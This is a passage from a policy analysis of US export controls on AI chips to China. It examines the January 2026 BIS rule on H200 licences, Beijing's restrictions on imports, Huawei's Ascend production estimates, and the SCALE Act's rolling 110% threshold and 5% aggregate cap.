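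The rule has no provision for updating these numbers. Once Nvidia was selling Rubin, the TPP ratio rose to between 4.8 and 9.5. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, describes the H200, part of Nvidia's Hopper generation, as two generations behind Rubin. It was one generation behind Blackwell when BIS wrote the rule. To keep the ratio at 2.7, BIS would have had to raise the limit to between 37,500 and 75,000, and a limit of 75,000 would have included the B300.

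The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) quoted its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". The January rule was a single update by officials, who set a threshold that was linked to the frontier when they wrote the rule but stays fixed afterwards.

### The conditions on each licence

To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify several things and supply evidence:

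- Volume: exports of a chip to China and Macau amount to no more than 50% of that chip's shipments to customers in the United States, counted as total TPP since it went on sale there.
- Supply: the exports will not delay any American order for advanced chips or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- Testing: an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States checks a sample from each shipment against the specifications in the application.
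- Use: the buyer is not military, screens its own customers, and will keep restricted parties from using the chips remotely.

The volume condition compares sales of the same model, so a limit of half the TPP is also a limit of half the chips. It rules out the strategy behind the H20, because a chip that Nvidia designed only for China would have no American shipments and so a cap of zero. The cap hardly grows for an old model, because American customers now buy newer ones, but it would grow every month for a new model.

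BIS's summary of the rule restricts it to chips "commercially available in the United States" when the rule came out. The amended regulation has no such cutoff date, so under its text alone, a later chip would also qualify if it stayed under both limits and sold well enough in the United States.

The easier policy covers only exports from the United States. Officials still presume denial when a seller ships from another country, or when a Chinese company wants the chips for a data centre abroad. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States for testing before sending them to China. The government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive in the United States, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* infers that BIS would approve only the H200 and MI325X, because the tariff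 applies only to those two chips. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

### Nearly 900,000 chips

The volume cap drew the most criticism because half of Nvidia's American sales would be a large number of chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) calculated that China could acquire almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, over twice the number CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce that year. Khawam repeated the figure in Lawfare and added that this was enough to train models at least as good as the American frontier models of the time. McGuire used analysts' estimates that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s in the United States, which would allow China a million H200s and possibly another million H100s. He wrote that a million H200s would increase the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250% compared with relying on its own chips.

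These comparisons depend on the estimate of Chinese production. McGuire's percentage implies about 400,000 H200 equivalents. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone was higher, at 880,000, partly because it counted chips with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. By that estimate, 900,000 H200s would roughly double China's supply rather than at least triple it. China's combined total would still be under 8% of Nvidia's estimated output for the year. The critics were right that the permitted volume was large by Chinese standards. Their claim about matching American frontier models assumes that one or a few companies could gather most of the chips.

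McGuire also thought the conditions were unworkable. He argued that a global shortage of high-bandwidth memory meant no exporter could credibly certify that making more chips for China would not affect American supply, and that Commerce would struggle to prove that an exporter had knowingly filed a false certificate. The most likely buyers included Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. He predicted that BIS would block most or all exports if it applied the rule faithfully, and would address none of the security concerns if it applied it loosely. CNAS called the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable and noted that the administration could change the rule or approve chips above the limits at any time.

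In defence of the policy, Lutnick told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed licence terms. Triolo also disputes the military label, arguing that the listed companies mainly serve consumers, and notes that the Defense Department withdrew an updated list that month under pressure from the White House. According to Triolo, the licence conditions had prevented any approvals as of late February. Washington later approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. BIS does not publish individual licences, so outsiders can't tell whether these buyers met strict terms or officials relaxed them.

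McGuire's strongest objection is that the rule sets a precedent: although it creates no explicit sliding scale, its logic would apply equally well to the next generation of chips. If officials allowed China half the number of GB300s (systems built around the B300) sold in the United States, China could buy 2.5 million in 2027. At 3.5 H100 equivalents each, they would amount to almost nine million H100s and add more than ten times as much computing power as China's own chips would provide.

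The administration has not taken that step. It turned down Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips, and Eastland reports that President Trump has repeatedly supported keeping them from China, a policy that Congress was moving to write into law. McGuire's concern still follows from the dependence argument. Once Huawei's chips match the H200, Chinese developers have less reason to stay with Nvidia, and keeping them there requires offering a better chip.

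### What happened to the H200

The dependence argument assumed that Chinese companies would buy American chips if Washington let them. The companies did want them. Beijing often said no.

The pattern began with the H20. Khawam recounts that after Washington allowed sales to resume in July 2025, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the chip, citing security. When President Trump approved the far more powerful H200 that December, officials held emergency meetings and told the large technology companies to pause their orders. By the time BIS issued its rule, Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

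Beijing later relaxed its position slightly. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July 2026 report that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of chips for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland.

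Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. According to Financial Express, this covers the whole Hopper range, and Nvidia did not report H200 sales separately. Even if all of it came from H200s at about $25,000 each, Nvidia would have sold around 96,000 chips, a ninth of the volume that CNAS thought the rule would allow. The Hong Kong stockpile is six times as large as those 96,000 chips, so most of it must have come from other quarters or from stock that Nvidia had not yet recorded as sold.

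On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Two plausible causes are Beijing's refusal to admit the chips and pressure in Washington. Huang had resigned the week before amid controversy and investigations over his personal ties to China, and BIS had tightened its remote-access rules the day before Kress's statement. A market analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. Huang returned as chief executive later that month, but in early December Nvidia was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

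The claim that these sales fund American research looks weak at this scale. The sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter, and the company forecast $130 billion for the next one without any data-centre computing revenue from China. A more open Chinese market would be worth much more. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would cost about $15 billion at the same assumed price, and CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which have a combined list price above $35 billion. Those orders are the best evidence that Chinese companies will buy American chips well behind the frontier.

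Prices in the unofficial market also show that demand for Nvidia's chips continued despite Beijing's discouragement, at least among companies that could not get enough computing power elsewhere. CNA's source said an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier.

A SemiAnalysis analyst quoted by Khawam shares McGuire's view that Beijing was holding out for better chips. Defenders of sales can also argue that Washington gave China reason to distrust it by banning the H20 in April 2025 and allowing it again in July. A published schedule tied to the best American chip might have been more credible. But Chinese officials and industry leaders want independence whatever Washington offers. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January 2026 that the purpose of importing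 was "to catch up better". A buyer with that aim would welcome a predictable supply of older chips and keep funding domestic replacements.

### Huawei's sales in 2026

If American sales held Huawei back, its business should have suffered when Nvidia returned and grown when Nvidia left, but the evidence on Huawei's shipments is thin. The company does not give a chip count. The nearest first-hand figure is from Wang, who said at the company's 2026 conference in Shanghai that it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes" (systems that link many chips closely) to over 370 customers. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports over 1,000 supernodes built from the Ascend 910C. Wang did not say how many chips each one held. If all were full CloudMatrix systems with 384 chips, they would contain at least 384,000, but that total includes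 earlier years as well as 2026.

Outside estimates are higher because they include chips sold in other forms. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million units for 2026 consists of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year and was also aiming for 750,000 950PRs. That number would fall short of demand, and the chip's price had reportedly risen by about 20%.

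While Huawei sells everything it can make, an H200 sold to a Chinese company takes no sale from Huawei and adds to China's computing power. This is the main weakness of the dependence argument in 2026, and it applies to any threshold above the level of Chinese chips. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028 as Chinese production grows. After that, Huawei would have to compete for customers, and older Nvidia chips might displace its products. The commercial case for a frontier-linked threshold would therefore get stronger just as Chinese chips become good enough that buyers lose interest in American chips sold after a long delay.

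Software habits could still create dependence in the meantime. Wang put the number of monthly active developers for Huawei's AI chips at 5,270, very few for a company that wants to replace Nvidia. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the finding holds, Chinese laboratories kept using American hardware without any legal sales of it. The same article quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying that the November rule on renting chips abroad "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that Chinese companies relied on those chips too.

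DeepSeek, by contrast, is moving toward Huawei's chips. Tom's Hardware reports that it gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so that engineers could adapt it to Ascend chips, offered Nvidia and AMD no such access, and runs its own services on Huawei hardware. According to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Ascend*, DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main chip for training its next model, V5, in 2027. Beijing had been willing to admit the H200 for training, so a successful V5 would remove Chinese developers' strongest remaining reason to want the H200.

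## Thresholds set relative to what China can make

A threshold that follows American progress can end up far above anything Chinese factories produce, and each sale then gives China a better chip than it could have made. A rival-linked threshold follows C, the performance of the best Chinese chip, instead of F. Officials choose a margin m and set

T = (1 + m) × C

With a 10% margin, American sales reduce the American lead per chip by a factor of at most 1.1, or about 9%. The lead F/T then grows whenever American chips improve faster than Chinese ones. But officials have to measure C, and a Chinese government that knows the formula can influence what they see.

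### Moolenaar's letter

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), proposed this design in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 25 August 2025 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The month before, Lutnick had talked of selling China America's "fourth best" chip. Moolenaar rejected both that idea and the idea of selling a chip with half the performance of the newest one, because they used American technology as the reference point. Half the TPP of Nvidia's B300 would have been 28,000, or 2.3 times the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 910C.

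Moolenaar also pointed out that American companies have different interests. Chip sales to China help Nvidia, but the buyers compete with American AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and with the cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. He thought that selling China even moderately better chips than it could make would undermine those companies. He accepted the dependence argument only for chips slightly better than Huawei's, which would keep Chinese customers on American hardware without adding much to what they could do.

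Moolenaar called his proposal a "rolling technical threshold" and based it on four measures:

- total processing performance (TPP);
- performance density;
- interconnect speed;
- memory bandwidth.

He described all four as measures that BIS already used to control AI chips, but BIS had dropped its interconnect test for these chips two years earlier, and category 3A090 had no memory-bandwidth test for processors.

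Each year, the intelligence agencies would assess which chips China could make and how many. Moolenaar wanted an assessment of medium or high confidence, the agencies' terms for how well the evidence supports a judgement. BIS would then allow sales of chips up to a "marginal improvement" on the best chip China produced at a commercially relevant scale. The letter did not give a number for either the improvement or the scale.

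As evidence that China was far behind, Moolenaar cited Lutnick's testimony that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips that year, 70 times as many. Moolenaar also cited a Financial Times report that DeepSeek had failed to train its latest model on Huawei chips because of persistent technical problems.

A limit on each chip does not limit the number of chips, and Moolenaar warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". He therefore proposed keeping China's total computing power, including both domestic production and imports, at or below 10% of the American total. BIS would judge each licence application partly by how much the chips would add to China's total. He wanted the same threshold to apply to chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. Cloud providers would have to screen customers, log jobs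 and refuse military users and frontier training runs. American buyers would have priority over Chinese buyers for scarce chips.

### The SCALE Act, clause by clause

Moolenaar turned the letter into a bill, H.R. 8306, on 15 April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, replaces the letter's "marginal improvement" with 110% and its "commercially relevant scale" with a quarter of demand. The bill covers China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any other country under a US arms embargo that the Secretary of State adds.

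1. Public metrics. Within 180 days, the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence must publish measures of AI hardware in the listed countries. These must include "total processing power", interconnect bandwidth and "memory capacity bandwidth". A classified annex would go to Congress.
2. Assessment. Within 90 days of each update to the metrics, the two officials must report to four congressional committees on the quantity and quality of the hardware. The report would cover chips installed in each country, chips that its companies own or rent abroad, and how its best chip compares with the state of the art.
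3. The limit. Within a year, and at least annually after that, the Secretary must set an upper limit of no more than 110% of the performance of the most capable qualifying Chinese chip. Officials would have to refuse licences for anything above it.
4. The production test. A chip qualifies only if its maker produces it steadily, in a volume sufficient to meet at least 25% of annual demand for AI hardware in all the restricted countries together. Prototypes and demonstration batches do not count.
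5. Denial by default. If no chip passes that test, officials must review every application under a policy of denial.
6. No reductions. The limit may not fall below the previous period's, unless the Secretary tells Congress in writing that a cut is necessary to address "a specific and identified national security threat".
7. The total. Every sale to the restricted countries' companies would need a licence. Officials would presume denial if a sale would push those countries' AI hardware above 5% of the amount in the United States, measured separately on each metric. Hardware that their companies rent abroad counts towards the 5%.
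8. Changing the metrics. The Secretary may add, change or remove metrics only from 24 months after the first assessment, and must give Congress 90 days' notice with reasons. During that time, either the House Foreign Affairs Committee or the Senate Banking Committee can block a change or removal with a written objection. Neither can block an addition.
9. Conditions on licences. Exporters would have to certify roughly what BIS's January 2026 rule already required for the H200, including the 50% volume cap. A new condition would stop cloud companies from passing model weights trained on the chips to customers whom the application did not name.

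Under another section, the act does not direct the Secretary to loosen controls because of an assessment, or to approve any licence. The 110% limit can rise if Huawei's chips improve, but BIS could still refuse every sale below it. House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) adds that existing restrictions would continue, including those on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. This protects the bill from the charge that it opens the Chinese market. It also weakens the promise of "business stability" in the bill's statement of policy, because Nvidia would know the most it could be allowed to sell but not whether it could sell anything.

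The bill's definitions would change which companies and products the controls cover. Existing controls depend on where a company is headquartered, whereas the bill would cover any company with more than 10% Chinese ownership, even one based in Singapore. It defines "AI hardware" as items in category 3A090 and related entries, plus anything the Secretary designates. The RTX 5090 gaming card would therefore need a licence for China, because its TPP is above 4,800 and the bill has no consumer exemption. The H20 would be outside the act unless the Secretary designated it, since Nvidia built it to fall just below 3A090.

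If the act became law on 1 January 2027, the metrics would be due by the end of June, the first assessment by about the end of September and the first limit by January 2028. Officials could not change a bad metric until September 2029. Nvidia made the 2022 interconnect test useless within weeks, so freezing the choice of metrics for two years looks like a mistake.

Congress has done little with the bill. In June 2026 the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026*, listed no co-sponsors. In August PolicySoup's tracker, *SCALE Act*, still showed the bill in committee without a vote. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed other export-control bills with Moolenaar's support, including the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage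 of Export Control Legislation*. Eastland reports that congressional leaders cleared the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act for the defence package in December. The SCALE Act was not among them, and it lapses when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The Commerce Department acted on one part of the letter with a November 2026 rule that restricts remote access by Chinese companies, but the rule uses a fixed limit instead of a rolling threshold. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule as closing a gap that China had used "for years".

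### 110 percent of which chip?

The reference chip in 2026 could be Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, or its Ascend 950. The 950 comes in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, with the same computing die. Epoch AI describes the 950PR as a chip for prefill, the arithmetic-heavy stage in which a model reads a prompt. The 950DT has faster memory and was due in the last quarter of 2026. The specifications in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* and Epoch AI, and bandwidth is in gigabytes per second.

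| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 3,200 | 784 |
| Limit at 110% | 13,235 | 3,520 | 862 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Limit at 110% | 8,800 | 1,760 | 2,200 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Limit at 110% | 8,800 | 4,400 | 2,200 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 900 |

The H200 exceeds the limit on TPP and memory bandwidth whichever Huawei chip the limit is based on, so the SCALE Act would have reversed the January 2026 decision to allow case-by-case review of H200 sales.

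The H20 is far below all three TPP limits, with less than a third of the 950's arithmetic performance, but its memory is faster than the 910C and 950PR limits allow. It also exceeds the 910C's interconnect limit by 4%. It meets every limit only if the reference chip is the 950DT. The H20 is useful for its memory, so the combined limits suit the bill's purpose better than a TPP limit alone would.

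The result also depends on what "memory capacity bandwidth" means. The committee's press release lists the metric as "memory capacity", which is how much data the memory holds. The H20 has 96 gigabytes and the 910C has 128, so under that definition the H20 would be well below the memory limit set by the 910C and would exceed only the interconnect limit.

The bill also does not explain how to pick the "most capable" chip when no chip is best on every metric. The 910C has 50% more TPP than the 950PR and twice its memory bandwidth, but the 950PR exchanges data with other chips 2.5 times as fast. If officials took the best Chinese figure for each metric, the limit would be 13,235 TPP, 4,400 for memory and 2,200 for interconnect, a combination that no Huawei chip has.

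It is also unclear whether to compare chips or whole systems, because "AI hardware" includes whole computers. Huawei's CloudMatrix system has a combined TPP of about 4.6 million, against about 2.9 million for an Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell B200s. If systems were compared, a Blackwell rack would fall below 110% of the Huawei product on TPP. Officials would presumably compare chips, since the bill bases its metrics on "individual chip capabilities, or where applicable aggregated". But exporters could cite "where applicable aggregated" to argue for comparing systems, and they would have an incentive to do so.

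Like the cap in the January rule, the bill's volume cap would block exports of the H20 and any other chip designed only for China. To export a chip at roughly Huawei's level, as the 110% limit seems to allow, a company would have to sell twice as many of them to Americans. Few American data centres would want such a chip, because they can buy Blackwell and Rubin chips instead.

The reference chip will change as Huawei releases new models. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2027 as the launch date for the Ascend 960. City News Service reported that Huawei now claims to be three quarters ahead of that schedule, although AsiaOne gives the third quarter of 2027 for the second version, the 960PR. The 960 has a TPP of about 16,000, which would raise the arithmetic limit to 17,600, above the H200's TPP.

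### Whether any chip meets a quarter of demand

Whether any of these limits applies depends on the production test, and published estimates for 2026 come out on both sides of it.

1. Demand. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, give figures from the market research firm IDC. Companies shipped 2.008 million AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. At the same rate, the year's total would be about 4.0 million, and a quarter of that is 1.0 million.
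2. Production. Epoch AI's estimate for the year is 1.5 million Huawei chips, made up of three models.
3. Comparison. Huawei's total is 37% of demand, but the bill tests each "individual item", so the models have to qualify separately.

The table also includes estimates from the Institute for Progress, which put Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents. *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites this range. One B300 has the same TPP as seven Ascend 950s. The last two rows assume that Huawei made only 950s.

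| What officials count | Chips in 2026 | Share of demand | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (Epoch AI) | 430,000 | 11% | no |
| Ascend 950PR (Epoch AI) | 750,000 | 19% | no |
| 950PR and 950DT as one item (Epoch AI) | 1,070,000 | 27% | yes |
| All as 950s, low estimate (Institute for Progress) | 434,000 | 11% | no |
| All as 950s, high estimate (Institute for Progress) | 1,120,000 | 28% | yes |

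If officials treat the two versions of the 950 as different items, nothing qualifies, and they must refuse every application. If they treat them as one item because they share a die, the 950 qualifies, and the TPP limit is 8,800. They would then have to choose which version's memory sets the bandwidth limit, which would be either 1,760 or 4,400. The H20's bandwidth of 4,000 is above the first limit and below the second.

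The passing results are fragile even on the higher estimates. Shipments understate demand when buyers can't get all the chips they want, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), Huawei's planned 750,000 950PRs are expected to fall short of demand. If demand were 4.3 million chips, only 7% above the shipment figure, the combined 950s would fail.

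The bill does not define demand, so officials could measure it in computing power instead of number of chips. The 1.07 million 950s have a combined TPP equal to about 540,000 H100s, which is a quarter of demand only if total demand is below 2.2 million H100 equivalents. If demand equaled Huawei's whole output plus the 900,000 H200s that CNAS expected the January rule to allow, it would be 1.8 million H100 equivalents, and the 950s would meet the threshold. They would fall short if Chinese companies wanted a further 400,000.

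The bill also counts only chips fabricated in China, which excludes 910Cs built around TSMC dies. It has no such rule for memory. If a chip also needed Chinese-made memory to qualify, Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Huawei's eligible output would fall to roughly a quarter of its current level under the bill, and no Huawei model would come close to meeting the test.

A sharp cut-off is defensible when officials can measure what it is based on well, but the leading estimates of what China can make differ by a factor of four. Depending on the estimate used, the result could be anything from a complete ban to sales of chips similar to the H20.

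### The 5 percent total

The limit on total computing power may make much of this irrelevant in practice. Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million. Adding Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 for Huawei's production in 2026 brings the total to about 2.9 million.

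A 5% limit would allow 2.9 million only if the United States had at least 58 million H100 equivalents at home. The Institute for Progress estimates total American output for 2026 at 6.89 million B300 equivalents, or about 24 million H100s. Even if all of them stayed in the country, the United States would need another 34 million from earlier years, when output was much lower. China therefore seems to be over the limit already, and that excludes the chips it rents abroad.

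The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the low end, the Chinese total is about 2.5 million and the United States would still need 50 million. The conclusion depends much more on the choice of 5%. At the 10% in Moolenaar's letter, the United States would need 29 million, which it might have had by the end of 2026.

If these figures are about right, BIS would presume denial for every application from the first day, even for chips within the 110% limit. An applicant could try to rebut that presumption, which is weaker than the policy of denial that applies above the limit. But nearly all the bill's measurement of individual Chinese chips would have no effect until the American total grew much faster than the Chinese one.

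### Measuring a competitor's factories

The 1990s computer controls also depended on knowing what other countries could do, and GAO auditors repeatedly found that officials did not know. It is harder to find out how many chips China makes than whether a computer is on sale in Tokyo. Lutnick projected at most 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025, but Baptista and Pan report that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of that year. Both numbers may be right, because Lutnick meant chips that Huawei could make domestically, while the shipment figure, from IDC, can include chips with TSMC dies. Anyone applying the 25% test would have to separate domestic production from total shipments.

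Chips can also perform worse than their specifications. Huawei announced the 950PR with 128 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, but the version in its Atlas 350 card has 112 gigabytes and 1.4 terabytes per second, according to TrendForce. A limit at 110% of the announced bandwidth would be 1.76 terabytes per second, 26% above what customers received. The gap is probably wider in use, given DeepSeek's trouble with training on Ascend chips. An American chip with 10% better specifications could give a Chinese laboratory an advantage much larger than 10%, because it would also come with Nvidia's software and more reliable connections.

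Beijing can influence the measurements in either direction. If it wanted better American chips, it could let Huawei advertise optimistic specifications, or tell Chinese factories to concentrate on a single model until it passed 25%. If it wanted to protect Huawei from competition, it could divide output among several models so that none qualified. Exaggerating specifications would be much easier than concentrating production on one chip, which has real drawbacks. Beijing also affects demand, since Chinese companies need official approval to import the Nvidia chips that Washington allows.

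Supporters of the bill can point to several protections. The Director of National Intelligence shares responsibility for the assessment and can use classified evidence. The list of metrics is a minimum, so officials could also publish speeds measured on purchased chips, and private companies already take Huawei's products apart. The words "not to exceed 110 percent" let the Secretary choose a smaller margin when the evidence is poor. These protections work well for performance, because testing one chip answers most questions. They help less with volume, which depends on factory yields and stockpiles that nobody outside China can measure.

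### When American sales succeed

The production test works against one of the bill's stated aims, which is to limit China's ability to make its own AI hardware by "crowding out" its domestic market with American products. Suppose the two versions of the 950 count as one item and supply 27% of Chinese demand. If American chips displaced 66,000 950s, about 6% of their sales, the share would fall to 25%, and any further loss would disqualify the chip. Officials would then have to refuse all licences, Chinese customers would go back to Huawei, its share would recover, and a later assessment could reopen the market. Companies that plan factory orders a year ahead could not rely on such a market, and Chinese buyers would come to distrust it.

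The bill refers to a volume "sufficient to fulfill" a quarter of demand, which might mean what Huawei could supply rather than what it sold. On that reading, a chip that lost customers to Nvidia would still qualify as long as factories kept making it. For now, Huawei sells everything it can produce, so American sales would displace little. But the test also requires sustained production, and a company that loses customers eventually cuts production. Congress could reduce the problem by setting a lower bar for staying qualified than for first qualifying.

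The margin is also small compared with the speed of Chinese improvement. If C grows by a factor g each year and officials' data are L years old, the permitted chip relative to the current best Chinese one is

T/C = 1.1 / gᴸ

Huawei plans to double performance with each yearly generation. At that rate (g = 2), the 10% advantage disappears in 50 days, and nine-month-old data would put T at about 65% of C. With growth of 36% a year, the advantage lasts less than four months. The annual cycle and the wait for a new chip to reach 25% of demand both make L longer than that. American chips under the limit would usually be weaker than the newest Chinese ones and compete mainly with older models. Under these conditions, the bill would protect the American lead well but do little to keep Chinese customers dependent on American chips.

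### A limit that cannot fall

The rule against reductions has the opposite effect when officials overestimate C. Suppose the first assessment wrongly accepted the 910C as a Chinese-made chip in volume production, which set the TPP limit at 13,235. A year later, officials might find that the best qualifying chip was the 950, which would justify a limit of 8,800. The rule would still keep the old limit, which is 50% higher.

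Even if regulators estimate C correctly, it can later fall. Huawei used a smaller area of computing silicon in the 950 than in the 910C, and the TPP of its flagship chip dropped by a third. A limit correctly based on the 910C would therefore have been too high for the 950.

The Secretary can reduce the limit by identifying a specific threat to national security, but it isn't clear that a mistake in an intelligence estimate would count as one. The bill is also unclear about what happens if a chip qualifies one year and none does the next. The denial clause would require officials to deny every licence, but under the clause on reductions the limit may "in no case" fall. The more natural reading is that the old limit stays in the regulations while officials deny every licence, though exporters could contest that in good faith.

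Supporters would answer that exporters need some assurance before they invest in a product for a restricted market, and that Chinese progress would soon make up for an overestimate. At Huawei's planned pace, a 50% error would disappear in about seven months, as the 960 replaced the 950. In the meantime, the Secretary could still refuse individual licences. These replies are mostly persuasive while Huawei keeps to its roadmap, but they are weaker if controls on chipmaking equipment hold down Chinese performance, because an early overestimate could then last for years.

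### Too generous or too strict

Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, favors stricter controls. He argues that computing power is China's main weakness in AI and that relaxing controls would "subsidize" its efforts to build its own chips. He says selling chips to China would not persuade it to stop those efforts, because it came to dominate solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and drones without comparable American export controls to provoke it. He also doubts that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is the right measure of American success, since better chips help Chinese companies train models and build cloud services that compete with American ones in other countries.

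His list of bills for the Senate to pass includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would put limits on the most capable chips into law and make Commerce certify sensitive licences to Congress. It does not include the SCALE Act. His position implies that matching China's best chip is the wrong test, because a company that can't get enough Huawei chips gains from any American chip, even one no better than Huawei's. The 5% total would meet this objection if officials enforced it, but the 110% limit alone would not.

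Tiahrt, the former congressman who urged a defence bill without chip provisions, was writing about the three bills in the defence package, but his argument also applies to controls of this kind. He voted for the 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of US restrictions, which damaged the industry Congress had meant to protect. He fears that chip customers will make the same choice, and he notes that Huawei's shipments in China rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later.

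The satellite comparison fits third countries better than China. A European satellite maker could replace American components with those of other allied suppliers, while a Chinese company that wants chips without American technology depends on Huawei and a few smaller domestic designers whose factories can't meet demand. The shipment figures do show Huawei taking sales that Nvidia lost. Nvidia's shipments in China fell by 44% over the same period, to 678,000, and Huang has complained that Washington made his company give up a $50 billion market. But IDC's numbers do not separate the effect of American controls from that of Beijing's import approvals, which Beijing would still have under a rival-linked threshold.

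For 2026, critics who would call the SCALE Act too strict describe it more accurately than those who want stricter controls. By the estimates above, either no Chinese chip qualifies or one barely does, and the 5% total appears to block sales in both cases. The second group's worry becomes more realistic if the Ascend 960 reaches a quarter of Chinese demand and the American stock of chips grows enough to make room under the total. The TPP limit would then jump from 8,800 to 17,600, and officials would have to decide whether to approve the H200 sales that the bill's sponsor wanted to prevent.

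## Limits on total computing power

The 5% limit in the SCALE Act would apply to China's whole stock of AI hardware, because a limit on each chip leaves the number of chips open. A buyer could match the TPP of 100,000 H100s with about 667,000 H20s. They cost far more to house, power and connect, but the thresholds in category 3A090 would not stop the purchase. An aggregate cap limits the sum instead. Officials can set one as:

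- a fixed total, which stays the same until someone rewrites the rule;
- a scheduled total, which rises by amounts that officials publish in advance;
- a share of another country's total, which moves with that country's computing power.

Suppose the United States starts with computing power equal to 10 million H100s and doubles it every year. Another country's limit starts at 1 million. A fixed schedule raises that limit by 500,000 a year, while a share rule keeps it at 10% of the American total. The table's figures are in millions of H100 equivalents, with the percentage of the American total in brackets.

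| Year | United States | Fixed total | Scheduled total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| 1 | 20 | 1 (5%) | 1.5 (7.5%) | 2 (10%) |
| 2 | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 2 (5%) | 4 (10%) |
| 3 | 80 | 1 (1.3%) | 2.5 (3.1%) | 8 (10%) |
| 4 | 160 | 1 (0.6%) | 3 (1.9%) | 16 (10%) |

Under the fixed total, the American lead grows from 10 times to 160 times without any new decision. Under this schedule it grows to 53 times, though officials could choose steps that match or exceed American growth. The share limit holds the lead at 10 times, but the other country's computing power still grows 16-fold. That is a poor result if the concern is what a country can do with a given amount of computing power, such as design weapons, regardless of who is ahead.

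### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule that used all three caps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), printed in the Federal Register on 15 January, extended the licence requirement for 3A090.a chips to the whole world and sorted countries into tiers.

1. Partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence after certifying how they would use them.
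2. The middle tier: every country in neither of the other groups, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. Sales there faced limits on quantity.
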